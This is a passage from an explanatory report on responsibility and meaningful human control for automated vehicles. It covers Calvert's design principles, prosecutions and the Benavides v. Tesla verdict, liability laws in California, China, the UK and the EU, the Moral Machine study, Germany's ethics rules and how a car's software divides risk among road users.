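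Even that knowledge may be spread over several teams, with one responsible for detecting pedestrians, another for planning the car's path and a third for remote assistance. The company might then know everything relevant without any individual knowing it all. Since tracing requires a human, the company could appoint someone who receives all the test results and agrees to answer for the car. A company statement accepting responsibility would not be enough, because it would not show that anyone there understands the car.

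The appointed person would also need power. A safety manager who understood the car and accepted responsibility, but could not delay its launch, would be in a moral crumple zone inside the company. The two demands of tracing do not explicitly include power, but a later list of four properties, used by George and colleagues, requires humans to have enough ability and authority to control the outcome.

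Having a designer meet the tracing condition in the driver's place is less satisfying for a supervised private car. If a manager at Tesla had understood Autopilot's limits and accepted responsibility for its crashes, the condition would have been met in the May 2016 crash. The car would still have failed to detect the truck, and the driver would still have been unable to supervise the car well. But a manager who expects to answer for inattentive drivers has a strong reason to design a car that copes with them.

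### From two conditions to design principles

Engineers need to know how to build such an arrangement in advance. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) derives nine principles from the literature on weapons, automated driving and healthcare, and on related ideas such as human oversight and certification. The principles are meant for any autonomous system, and the examples here apply them to cars.

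| Principle | Example |
|---|---|
| Distinguish people close to the operation from those further away | List the driver and remote supervisor separately from designers, regulators and society |
| Tracing | Name someone who understands the car, can act and accepts responsibility |
| Tracking | Check that the car responds to human reasons, and let people challenge its behaviour |
| Consider the whole system | Test the car together with its driver, its remote staff and the rules it operates under |
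| Use the conditions for both design and evaluation | Apply them before launch and again to cars on the road |
| Keep updating the system and the people | Change the software after incidents, and train drivers |
| Involve many stakeholders | Consult pedestrians and cyclists as well as buyers |
| Make joint control clear | Specify who steers, who watches and who can overrule whom |
| Provide redundancy | Have a backup for when the software or the driver fails |

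Calvert's diagram places the people involved in layers around the car. The user and any remote supervisor are closest, followed by designers and those who train users, then government and society. This makes it harder to overlook people who influence the car from a distance. For the car in the 2016 crash, for example, an engineer drawing the diagram would have had to ask who was training Tesla's customers, and might have found that nobody was.

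The principles set no thresholds, and Calvert leaves the details to each field. A designer may never be able to declare the job finished. Suryana's doctoral thesis from June 2026, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, includes the proposition that nobody will ever hear a system described as "fully under meaningful human control".

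The principle about updating relies on Calvert's expectation that users will become more capable of exerting control as they gain experience with a system. The Tesla interviews give reason to doubt this. With experience, some drivers had learned where they needed to be careful, but some had also become more relaxed. A designer who counts on drivers to improve with practice should check whether they are still watching the road after a year.

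Redundancy raises a similar problem. Calvert points out that the theory of meaningful human control did not previously include redundancy, and suggests that a user or remote supervisor could serve as a backup. But a bored driver is a poor backup, and may be unable to take over if given only a second or two. A second automated system, such as an independent emergency brake, would often be more reliable. Somebody would still have to understand how the two systems work together and answer for them when both fail.

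## How law divides responsibility among makers, operators and drivers

Courts have to deal with crashes even when no one both understood the vehicle and accepted responsibility for it. Prosecutors have charged people at the wheel, a jury has split the fault between a driver and a carmaker, and legislators have begun to hold a company legally responsible in place of the driver.

| Who answers | Example | Status in early December 2026 |
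|---|---|---|
| The person at the wheel | Prosecutions over crashes in Tempe and Gardena | Both ended in probation in 2023 |
| Driver and maker together | Benavides v. Tesla | Tesla's appeal pending |
| A company in place of the driver | California's AB 1777 | Police notices in use since 1 July 2026 |
| A company in place of the driver | China's revised Road Traffic Safety Law | Draft, first read in August 2026 |
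| Several parties with fixed roles | UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Passed, with full effect planned for late 2027 |
| The software itself | European Parliament's "electronic persons" | Proposed in 2017, never adopted |

The law often makes one party pay for harm when another is to blame. Knowledge and power matter for liability as well as blame, because the threat of liability makes cars safer only if the liable party can do something to reduce the risk.

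### The person at the wheel

Rafaela Vasquez was the safety driver in the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. According to DW's *Safety driver charged in fatal Uber crash* (2020), prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide and accused her of being distracted by her phone, and she pleaded not guilty. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment instead and received three years of supervised probation. The original charge carried at least a year in prison, KTNV reported, but under the plea agreement her offence could become a misdemeanour if she completed probation.

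In Arizona, endangerment means recklessly exposing someone to a substantial risk of death or injury. Vasquez was therefore convicted for the risk she took, and the conviction does not settle how responsible she was for the death.

Uber faced no criminal charge, since a county attorney concluded in 2019 that there was no basis for one. The company reached a private settlement with Herzberg's family. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) regarded Vasquez's inattention as the main cause. It also named Uber's inadequate safety procedures and ineffective oversight of its drivers as contributing factors, according to Newsday, along with the state's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk.

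Vasquez knew that her job was to watch the road, and she could probably have braked in time if she had been watching, so she seems to deserve some blame. Uber knew more, since it had decided that the car would neither brake nor warn her in an emergency, and it could have changed that across its fleet. Yet Vasquez got a criminal record, while Uber paid money. This is close to what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, although a safety driver who looks away from the road is not simply a scapegoat.

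Kevin Aziz Riad was a private driver using a product sold to the public. On 29 December 2019 his Tesla Model S left a freeway in Gardena, California, with Autopilot on, ran a red light at 74 miles per hour and hit a Honda Civic, killing two people. Autobody News' *Tesla Driver in Fatal Model S Crash in CA Gets Probation* describes the case as probably the first American felony prosecution of a driver using a system like Autopilot. Aziz Riad pleaded no contest to two counts of vehicular manslaughter with gross negligence, accepting conviction without admitting guilt. He faced more than seven years in prison but got two years of probation. Fortune (2023) reported that a judge later ordered him to pay $23,000 in restitution.

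Experts quoted in The Star's *As a criminal case against a Tesla driver wraps up* (2023) saw the charges as a warning to drivers that they cannot rely on systems like Autopilot. A warning may deter deliberate neglect, but it can do little about unintended lapses in attention. Around the time of the restitution order, Tesla recalled more than two million cars to fix the system meant to check that drivers are paying attention. A software update could help reduce inattention in all of those cars, which prosecutions could not do.

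### Fault shared with the maker

In lawsuits over Autopilot, Tesla usually argued that the driver was to blame, and sometimes this worked. The argument was less successful in Benavides v. Tesla, where the people hurt were outside the car.

Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes a crash in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019. George McGee was driving his Model S home on a two-lane road with Autopilot engaged, and had pressed the accelerator to reach 62 miles per hour where the limit was 45. While on a call to book a flight, he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, a 22-year-old student standing beside it, and severely injuring her friend Dillon Angulo.

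Tesla's instructions told drivers to use Autopilot only on divided highways without stop signs or crossing traffic, but the car let McGee switch it on anyway. Drivers who ignored its warnings to pay attention got a "strikeout", which kept Autopilot off until they put the car in park and then back into drive. McGee had 23 strikeouts in the three months he had owned the car, including one on that trip.

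In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs and was not a defendant, so Tesla had to pay only for its own share of the harm. The jury valued the total harm at about $129 million, and Tesla's share came to $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter.

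The result would probably have been different if McGee himself had been hurt and had sued. Most American states would award nothing to a driver who bore two thirds of the fault, according to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). Most people killed in Autopilot crashes have been the drivers, so in a more typical case the division of fault that cost Tesla $243 million would cost it nothing in most states, even with the same design flaw.

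### Was Tesla's third fair?

The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. Business groups support it in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). Their brief identifies three features that the plaintiffs said the car should have had:

- Geofencing, which would have stopped McGee from using Autopilot on that road.
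- A camera to check whether he was watching the road.
- Automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane.

Under Florida law, a product can be defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced its foreseeable risks. Under either test, a court has to judge a 2019 car by what was known in 2019. The brief argues that none of the three features was customary then, that ordinary buyers would not have expected them, and that no car on sale could have prevented the crash. It adds that cars designed to brake for hazards outside the lane would also brake for things that are not there, which could cause rear-end collisions.

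This last objection is a good one, and it makes the braking theory the weakest of the three. The other two features were already in use. General Motors had launched Super Cruise in 2017 with a camera that monitored the driver's face, and the system worked only on mapped highways. The same year, after investigating the fatal Tesla crash of May 2016, the NTSB recommended that carmakers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. Tesla knew about the problem and could have fixed much of it with software.

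It is less clear whether the fix would have saved Benavides. McGee had his foot on the accelerator, and distracted drivers can run stop signs in ordinary cars too. The case against Tesla depends on the idea that McGee would not have bent down for the phone, or not for so long, if he had thought he was driving. On appeal, the plaintiffs argue that he was misled about how safe Autopilot was (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). The Chamber replies in its brief that a manufacturer need not warn people about obvious dangers such as distracted driving. But that danger may be less obvious than in an ordinary car if the car's maker advertised it with the words "The car is driving itself."

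In its brief, the Chamber calls large verdicts an "innovation tax" that will lead companies to leave out safety technology. An association of plaintiffs' lawyers answers that liability gives companies a reason to build safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). Under the geofencing and camera theories, a company is liable for offering driver assistance without limits on where people can use it or an adequate check that they are watching the road. A company can respond by adding the limits, so the Chamber's worry is weaker than it would be if the jury had punished Tesla merely for offering driver assistance.

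The punitive damages raise a separate question because, unlike compensation, they express blame. The Washington Legal Foundation argues in *Benavides v. Telsa, Inc* (2026) that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve them. The Chamber's brief adds that the car met all industry standards of its time, though that means little if those standards did not cover the features in dispute. However, the jury heard evidence of earlier crashes and exaggerated claims about Autopilot, as well as suggestions that Tesla had deleted data from the crash.

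If Tesla knew that drivers were using Autopilot on the wrong roads and kept exaggerating what it could do, it deserves some blame. Whether $200 million in punitive damages is the right amount is a separate question. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to reverse the verdict or at least limit the punitive award to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Based on Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, that limit would be about $128 million. The appeal was still pending on 9 November, when Curley (2026), in *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, reported Tesla's latest argument that McGee's recklessness had caused the crash.

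### How people divide blame in experiments

The percentages of fault a jury assigns depend on how ordinary people think about blame, and psychologists have studied this using imaginary crashes. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, asked people about cars with a primary driver, who drives, and a secondary driver, who can step in. Either could be a human or a machine. In some stories, the primary driver was about to hit a pedestrian and the secondary driver failed to step in, so both made a mistake. In others, the primary driver was driving safely until the secondary driver took over and hit someone, so only the secondary driver did.

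When only one driver made a mistake, people blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When a human and a machine both made mistakes, they blamed the machine less. Awad and colleagues warn that juries may therefore be too lenient towards faulty software in shared-control cars, and suggest that national regulation might do better.

McGee's case seems to fit the pattern, since both he and the car failed and the jury gave him twice Tesla's share of the responsibility, but one verdict cannot confirm it. McGee was speeding, looking for a phone and using Autopilot where he had been told not to, so he may have deserved two thirds. The jurors had also heard far more evidence than participants in an experiment get from a short story.

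People seem to judge automated cars more harshly than human drivers. Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021) compared the two in two studies, reported in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*. People gave less blame when the situation was more difficult, but they blamed the automated car more than the human even when the situation might be harder for a car. In *Public perception and autonomous vehicle liability* (2025), De Freitas, Zhou and colleagues ran three experiments with 5,916 participants, describing crashes that were somebody else's fault. People still held the maker of a blameless automated car more liable than a blameless human driver. The automated car caught their attention, and they found it easier to imagine how it might have avoided the crash.

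These results are compatible because the later studies compare a machine with a human in the same position, whereas Awad and colleagues studied a human and a machine sharing control of one car. If the pattern holds outside the laboratory, juries may be too lenient with makers of Level 2 systems and too harsh on robotaxi companies. This would be unfortunate because Level 2 cars are much more common and their makers can already blame the driver.

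### The company in the driver's place

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo car for an illegal U-turn but had no driver to ticket. The state had already passed a law for such cases, AB 1777. According to Plural Policy's summary, it lets police issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" when they see a car break a traffic rule while its automated system is engaged.

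In California, a notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance goes to the manufacturer of the automated driving technology. California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) describes the procedure, which began on 1 July. An officer can leave the notice in the car with the registration and insurance papers. The manufacturer then has 72 hours to send it to the Department of Motor Vehicles, or 24 hours if the officer thought the car's driving endangered people and asked for a priority review. A manufacturer that does not send the notice may lose its permit.

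Before the law took effect, Land Line reported critics' complaints that it set no penalty for receiving a notice. The department has partly answered them by telling the press that it will investigate each notice and decide what the company must fix, and that it may restrict, suspend or revoke the permit of a company that cannot fix the problem (The Washington Times, 2026). That threat is more suitable than a fine, because a traffic ticket for a few hundred dollars would mean nothing to Waymo, but losing its California permit would stop hundreds of thousands of rides a week.

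The law is also right to hold the manufacturer responsible. *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles* gives the official reason, that "the manufacturer is the entity responsible for correcting the behavior". Unlike a remote assistant or a passenger, the manufacturer holds the recordings, understands the software better than anyone else and can change every car at once.

The notice reaches the regulator through the company, which is the weak point because companies can leave things out, as the Cruise case showed. It would be safer if police also sent a copy directly to the department. The notices also don't affect compensation, so a person hurt by a robotaxi still has to rely on insurance or sue.

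China is considering a national version. In August 2026, its legislature held a first reading of a revised Road Traffic Safety Law with a chapter on automated vehicles, as Xinhua's *China enhances legal framework for autonomous vehicles in draft road safety law* (2026) reports. The public could comment until 26 September, according to MLex's *China seeks feedback on road-safety law revision covering autonomous vehicles* (2026).

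Under the draft, the manufacturer or importer is responsible for traffic violations while the automated system is active, unless it can prove that the violation was unrelated to the system. The law professor Zheng Zhifeng explains to Liu (2026), in *为自动驾驶划定安全红线*, that a human driving an ordinary car is naturally responsible for accidents, but it is not really appropriate to hold the human responsible when the system is driving.

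In the unofficial English translation published by Newly Possible, the draft's rule about manufacturers covers violations such as running a red light, but does not shift compensation for injuries to them. The ordinary rules for compensation still apply: compulsory insurance pays first, the party at fault pays the rest, and a manufacturer pays if a defect caused the crash. News reports often describe the draft as moving liability to the carmaker at Level 3, but it names no level. It defines an automated vehicle as one that performs the whole driving task under its design conditions, which would include Level 3.

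The size of the penalty is unsettled too. An ordinary driver would pay 50 to 200 yuan for a routine violation (roughly $7 to $30), and the draft leaves the procedure for manufacturers to later rules. Other articles would probably do more for safety:

- The manufacturer must make sure that the system cannot be activated outside its design conditions.
- It must describe those conditions truthfully, and may not advertise the car as able to do more.
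- It must train owners and give them manuals and videos that they can understand.
- The authorities can suspend or ban a system that endangers road safety.

The first two would have applied directly to McGee's car if it had been an automated vehicle as the draft defines the term. But the chapter treats cars with only driver assistance as ordinary cars. Drivers of Level 2 systems, by far the larger group in China, would remain responsible for violations while using them.

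Making the manufacturer prove its innocence is sensible, since it has the data, but this doesn't help much if nobody else can check them. iChongqing warns that a carmaker can reject a claim by saying that its records look normal, without disclosing what the sensors recorded. The draft improves on this by letting traffic police retrieve data after a crash and requiring the manufacturer to cooperate, but an owner or a victim would still depend on the police for the data. City News Service also asks whether the driver or the carmaker would face criminal punishment after a serious crash, which the chapter on automated vehicles does not settle.

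### Roles assigned before anything goes wrong

The British Parliament tried to settle such questions in advance. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 distinguishes three roles:

| Role | Who has it | What they answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised self-driving entity | Usually the carmaker or software developer | How the vehicle drives itself |
| Licensed operator | A company running vehicles with no driver on board | Overseeing journeys and dealing with problems |
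| User-in-charge | A person in the vehicle who is able to take over | Driving after a handover, and duties such as insurance |

While the vehicle is driving itself, the user-in-charge has immunity from prosecution for how it drives. If the vehicle speeds or runs a red light, the authorities pursue the authorised entity, which may have to pay a penalty, fix the fault or give up its authorisation. The user loses this immunity if they do not take over within a set period after the vehicle issues a "transition demand".

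This arrangement meets the test of knowledge and power better than the others. The authorised entity knows the software and can change it. The user-in-charge, who may be reading, is not responsible for things they were not required to watch. Companies commit a crime if they withhold safety information from the government or provide false safety information, and the penalty is heavier if someone dies or is seriously injured. Managers can also be guilty, so someone inside the company has a strong reason to understand the vehicle and accept responsibility for it, as tracing requires. The Act also restricts marketing that might lead people to think an ordinary car can drive itself.

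Its safety standard is open to argument. The government has to write principles that aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This is stricter than a comparison with the average for all drivers, which includes those who are drunk or tired, but nobody collects crash statistics for careful and competent drivers alone.

The handover is the riskiest part for the user. Someone who has been reading for an hour has to understand the traffic within the set period, and is then responsible for the driving like anyone else. Whether that is fair depends on how long the period is and whether ordinary users can understand the traffic in that time, which engineers would have to test. The Act does little for people who supervise a Level 2 system, because they are still driving and get no immunity.

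None of this has been tested in court. The government said in June 2025 that it would bring the full Act into effect in the second half of 2027 and that pilot services would start in spring 2026.

For victims, Britain's older Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 matters more. If an insured vehicle causes a crash while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim first and can then claim the money back from whoever was responsible. The victim does not have to prove anything about software. Russia's government has put a similar idea before its parliament. Klerk.ru's *Кабмин внесет законопроект с требованиями к беспилотным автомобилям* reports that the insured owner would pay first. The money could then be recovered from the manufacturer or developer for a software failure, from a service centre for bad maintenance, or from a remote operator for their own mistake. If there was no driver,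 or nobody can identify one, the owner would be liable, according to Kommersant's *Правительство внесло в Госдуму проект о регулировании движения беспилотных авто*.

Having the insurer pay first and settle liability later clearly separates compensation from blame. An owner whose robotaxi received a faulty software update has done nothing wrong, and the payment does not imply otherwise. But the scheme works only if the insurer then recovers the money from whoever was at fault. If it finds raising premiums cheaper than suing the carmaker, owners will bear the cost even though they have no control over the software. Families who want somebody punished would also still face the retribution gap that Danaher described.

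### The software as driver or as person

In February 2016 NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, seemed to take a step toward holding software itself legally accountable. Google had asked how federal safety standards applied to a planned car with no steering wheel or pedals. The agency answered that it would treat the self-driving system as the "driver", because nobody inside could drive the car.

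The letter addressed how to apply federal standards to a car with no human driver, which was much less than the headlines suggested. The standards refer to a driver in order to specify, for instance, who must be able to see a warning light. The letter did not address whether the software could owe money or deserve punishment. Even for the standards, the agency's interpretation solved only part of the problem. One rule required a foot-operated brake, which Google's system could not use, so the company would have needed an exemption or a new rule.

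Texas later explicitly separated driving from legal responsibility. A 2017 statute treated the automated system as licensed to drive but made the system's owner the "operator" responsible for traffic violations. Calling software the driver is harmless as long as the law also identifies the company responsible for it.

The European Parliament went further in a resolution of February 2017, which asked the European Commission to consider giving the most sophisticated robots the status of "electronic persons", responsible for paying for the damage they cause. Supporters could point out that companies are legal persons although they have no feelings. A robot with its own insurance fund could pay a victim even if nobody could work out which of its makers was at fault.

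More than 150 experts in law, robotics and ethics signed an open letter in 2018 against the idea of electronic persons. They thought it rested on an overestimate of what robots could do, and that the comparison with companies fails because a company has people who represent and direct it. In *Of, for, and by the people*, Bryson, Diamantis and Grant (2017) made the more practical objection that a manufacturer could protect itself by assigning liability to an electronic person and giving it very little money.

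The practical objection to electronic personality seems decisive for cars. A driving system cannot be deterred by a lawsuit, owns only what others give it, and cannot decide to test itself more carefully. Electronic personality would therefore place liability on the one party that cannot respond by improving safety. The fund could still be useful, but compulsory insurance provides the same money without creating a new kind of legal person. Parliament itself dropped the idea in 2020, when it called for liability rules for AI and said that such systems should not have legal personality.

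The European Union instead extended liability for defective products. Its new Product Liability Directive counts software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone was negligent, so a manufacturer may have to pay without being to blame. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and if the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.

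## Which human values should guide a vehicle, and who chooses them

Liability law gives carmakers a reason to prevent crashes, but it doesn't settle how they should balance one person's safety against another's, or against other people's time. A car that slows down for every parked van protects pedestrians but delays everyone behind it. Tracking requires a car to respond to the relevant human reasons, whatever counts as a reason, so somebody has to decide which values matter and how much.

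### From a value to a speed

Value-sensitive design is a method for building human values into a technology from the start. It has roughly four steps, which lead from the people a technology affects to a specification that engineers can test. For a crossing hidden behind a parked van, they might go like this:

1. Name the people affected. *Designing for Values*, a textbook chapter, counts anyone a technology affects as a stakeholder, whether or not they use it. Here that includes the pedestrian behind the van, the passenger, the driver following the car and the people who live on the street.
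2. Identify what they value. The pedestrian wants to cross unhurt, the passenger wants to arrive on time, the driver behind wants no sudden braking, and the residents want less noise.
3. Turn each value into norms, which are commands or prohibitions. For the pedestrian's safety, one norm would be to approach a crossing slowly enough to stop for anyone who might be on it.
4. Turn the norms into technical requirements, usually with numbers in them.

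Suppose the car's sensors can detect the whole crossing only from 10 metres away, and the car takes half a second to react and brakes at 5 metres per second squared. It needs 0.5*v* + *v*²/10 metres to stop from a speed of *v* metres per second. This distance is 10 metres when *v* is about 7.8, so the requirement would limit the car to 28 km/h at that point.

In *Translating Values into Design Requirements* (2013), the philosopher Ibo van de Poel arranged values, norms and requirements in a "value hierarchy" of this kind. *How do we integrate these values in our solution?*, a guide from the European farm-technology project IoF2020, adds that designers translate each layer into the next and cannot simply deduce it. Another team might start from the same value and require the car to stop at every crossing it cannot fully see, which would protect pedestrians better but burden everyone else much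 more.

In *Value Sensitive Design for Autonomous Vehicle Motion Planning*, Thornton, Lewis and colleagues applied the method to a hidden pedestrian crossing. Their software controls the car's acceleration according to how likely it is that somebody is crossing, and they tested it on a real vehicle on a closed course. *Autonomous Vehicle Speed Control for Safe Navigation of Occluded Pedestrian Crosswalk* (2018) points out that the speed limit is only an upper bound, and that the car will probably have to go slower to be safe.

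The method's main advantage is that people can see where they disagree. A residents' group that thinks 28 km/h is too fast can ask whether the designers forgot somebody, chose too weak a norm or overestimated the brakes. But the method does not rank the values, so if the pedestrian's safety conflicts with the passenger's punctuality, it doesn't settle how much delay is acceptable.

### The unavoidable crash

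For years, much of the debate about values in automated driving concerned a rarer and more dramatic conflict. Himmelreich (2018) describes a typical case in *Never Mind the Trolley*, in which a person suddenly appears in the path of a car approaching a tunnel. The car can run the person over, or swerve into the tunnel wall and kill its passenger. Philosophers call such situations trolley cases, after a 1960s thought experiment about a runaway tram. Basl and Behrends observe in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles* that the question of how to program cars for accidents came to dominate public and academic discussion.

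The largest study of the question was the Moral Machine, a website that went online in June 2016. Visitors saw 13 dilemmas per session in which a car had to kill one of two groups of up to five characters, and they clicked on the outcome they preferred. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

The dilemmas varied nine factors at once: whether the characters were humans or pets, how many there were, their age, sex, fitness and social status, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, whether the pedestrians were crossing legally, and whether the car had to swerve to spare them. The website varied these factors at random, so the researchers could estimate how much each one affected people's choices.

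People most strongly preferred sparing humans over pets, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. A young character's chance of being spared was 49 percentage points higher than an old character's. People also favoured women over men, athletes over overweight people, and executives over homeless people, though less strongly.

Awad and colleagues sorted 130 countries into three clusters with similar preferences. People in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, had a much weaker preference for sparing the young than people elsewhere. People in the Southern cluster, which includes Latin America and France, had a stronger preference for sparing women and a weaker one for sparing humans over pets. People from countries with more economic inequality more strongly favoured sparing high-status characters.

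### From what people prefer to what cars should do

None of this shows that a car should spare a child before a pensioner. A survey measures what people would choose, but they may choose badly, and even a good choice may not be a useful guide if the situation is too unlike real driving.

The Moral Machine's scenarios assumed certainty about who was in front of the car and who would die. Awad and colleagues admit that this is technologically unrealistic, but they needed the assumption to keep the project manageable. It makes a big difference. Suppose a car can avoid three pedestrians only by swerving into one, who will certainly die. If the three would also certainly die, swerving saves two lives. But if there is a 30% chance that the three "pedestrians" are a detection error, and each has a 50% chance of survival if real, the expected number of deaths from going straight is 3 × 0.7 × 0.5,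 or 1.05, barely more than the one death from swerving.

The dilemmas also left out most questions of fault and law. Visitors learned whether pedestrians were crossing legally, but not what had caused the emergency. In the example that Awad and colleagues published, the car's brakes suddenly fail. If the fleet company had skipped the last brake inspection, that would surely matter, since the pedestrians had no part in it. Nobody asked visitors whether a court should accept their choice.

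A more serious problem is that majority preferences can be biased. If most people would save executives over homeless people, that is a reason not to build majority preferences into the software. The visitors were also volunteers, so they did not represent their countries. Each dilemma offered only a choice of which group to kill, so someone who thought age should make no difference couldn't say so in any one dilemma.

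Himmelreich doubts that such dilemmas can arise in the form philosophers describe. If the car is going slowly enough to choose whom to hit, the passenger will probably survive hitting a wall, so the choice is no longer between two deaths. If it is going fast enough to kill the passenger, it may have too little control to choose. *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem* (2019) argues from the physics of tyres and brakes that braking in a straight line is always less risky than swerving. "Always" is a strong claim, but it is hard to find a better default than straight-line braking for a car that is unsure what it has seen.

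Awad and colleagues have a reasonable defence. They argue that however rare the dilemmas are, people need to agree beforehand on how cars should handle them. Himmelreich, a critic, agrees that rarity is no objection, since even rare situations will happen over enough miles. Awad and colleagues say that policymakers should know what the public thinks, because people who reject a car's ethics may refuse to buy it or to tolerate it on the road, but they don't say that governments should follow the results. They also note that their volunteers probably resemble the people who will use driverless cars first.

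A government that plans to ignore the public's preference for sparing children would benefit from knowing how strong that preference is, so that it can prepare an explanation. This justifies doing the survey, but not programming the preference into cars.

### The German rules

Germany had already rejected that option. In June 2017, the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), appointed by the transport minister, published 20 rules. Rule 9 strictly prohibits "any distinction based on personal features (age, gender, physical or mental constitution)" when an accident is unavoidable. The federal government adopted an action plan to implement the rules that August, according to Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*.

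Awad and colleagues point out that this rule clashes with the preference for the young, and they predict a strong backlash the first time a car sacrifices children. They may be right about the backlash, but the rule protects a 70-year-old's equal right to cross the road alive, which people cannot express by choosing between two pictures. It also means engineers don't have to build a car that guesses people's age and health to decide whom to hit.

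Some of the other rules are less controversial. A car must accept damage to animals or property if this prevents injury to people, which fits the Moral Machine's results. Its designers should also prevent dilemmas by making the car drive defensively and pose as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users.

Rule 9's treatment of numbers is the hardest part to interpret. It prohibits offsetting victims against one another, yet under the same rule "general programming to reduce the number of personal injuries may be justifiable". One way to reconcile these is to distinguish a policy from a choice between particular people. A policy of braking earlier lowers the risk for everyone, and nobody knows in advance who will benefit. Steering into one person to spare three uses that person's death to save the others. The distinction is less clear for software than for a human driver, because a programmer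 who tells the car to steer towards the smaller group is also setting a policy in advance. The commission accepted that genuine dilemmas depend too much on the situation to be standardised.

### Small risks on ordinary streets

A car divides risk among people on every trip, even if it never faces a choice between two deaths. The engineer Noah Goodall (2017), in *Risk Management*, analyzes the ethics of driving in terms of these risks, and Himmelreich adds other values, such as mobility and the environment.

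In risk analysis, a risk is the harm an event would do multiplied by its probability. In one of Goodall's examples, a car in the middle lane has a large truck on its left and a small car on its right. It can reduce the total risk by keeping a little closer to the small car, because hitting the truck would be worse. But this shifts some of the risk onto the people in the small car, who never agreed to it. The effect on any one trip is tiny, but over millions of miles, people in small cars would have slightly more crashes.

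Himmelreich gives two reasons why such choices matter more for software than for human drivers. People slow down for a crossing by feel, whereas software needs precise instructions or examples to learn from. A company's software also drives every car in its fleet, so its choices have a much larger effect than one driver's habits. Suppose a slightly faster approach to hidden crossings adds a 1 in 100 million chance of hitting someone each time. A person who passes ten such crossings a day for 50 years will almost certainly never hit anyone because of it, but a fleet that passes ten million a day will hit an extra person every ten days on average.

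A car that learned from human drivers could learn their biases. Himmelreich cites studies in which drivers' willingness to yield to pedestrians varied with the pedestrians' age and race. The law can also create a bias. American courts base damages partly on the victim's lost income, so manufacturers have a financial incentive to make their cars drive more carefully in rich neighbourhoods than in poor ones. Trolley cases would not reveal this bias, because the car never has to choose between a rich pedestrian and a poor one.

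### Three ways to divide a risk

Once a designer has estimated the risks, several principles can guide the choice among them. Suppose a car has to pass a cyclist and a pedestrian on a narrow street and can do it in three ways. The numbers below are invented and show serious injuries per 100 million passes.

| Plan | Passenger | Cyclist | Pedestrian | Total | Highest individual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
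| A | 1 | 8 | 1 | 10 | 8 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 | 6 |
| C | 3 | 5 | 4 | 12 | 5 |

A designer who wants to minimise total risk will choose Plan A. One who wants everyone to face the same risk will choose Plan B. One who wants to protect whoever is worst off will choose Plan C, because its highest individual risk is the lowest of the three.

Plan B shows the problem with caring only about equality. Everyone, including the cyclist, is safer under Plan C, so choosing B would injure more people of every kind in order to spread the injuries more equally. Equality can still matter when it does not make everyone worse off.

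The choice between A and C is harder. Compared with C, plan A prevents two injuries per 100 million passes, but it leaves the cyclist with 80% of the risk and the passenger, who benefits from the trip, with only 10%. The last sentence of Germany's Rule 9 expresses a similar concern about crashes. It forbids those who create traffic risks from sacrificing people who are not involved.

One argument for Plan A is that people would choose it if they didn't know which road user they would be. MIT Media Lab's *Future forward proposal for a system of streets and autonomous vehicles* describes a hypothetical city of shared vehicles in which anyone is as likely to be walking as riding. People there could agree to minimise total harm because it would be in everyone's interest. Someone with an equal chance of being the passenger, the cyclist or the pedestrian faces a risk of 3.3 under Plan A and 4 under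 Plan C. But real people don't take these roles at random, and someone who cycles to work every day and never takes a taxi would nearly always be the cyclist. John Rawls, the philosopher who made reasoning from ignorance of one's own position famous, used it to defend giving priority to the worst off.

A mixture seems better than any of the three principles alone. A regulator could limit the risk that a car may impose on any one person, and let designers minimise the total risk within that limit. A limit of 6 rules out Plan A, and Plan C has the lowest total of the remaining plans. Engineers can build principles like these into the software that plans a car's path, but somebody still has to choose the limit.

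The meaning of "worst off" also matters. An elderly pedestrian is more likely than a young one to die from the same impact, so a car that gives slow walkers more room protects the people most at risk. This does not seem to break the German ban on using personal features to choose a victim, which applies once an accident is unavoidable.

### A cyclist and a double yellow line

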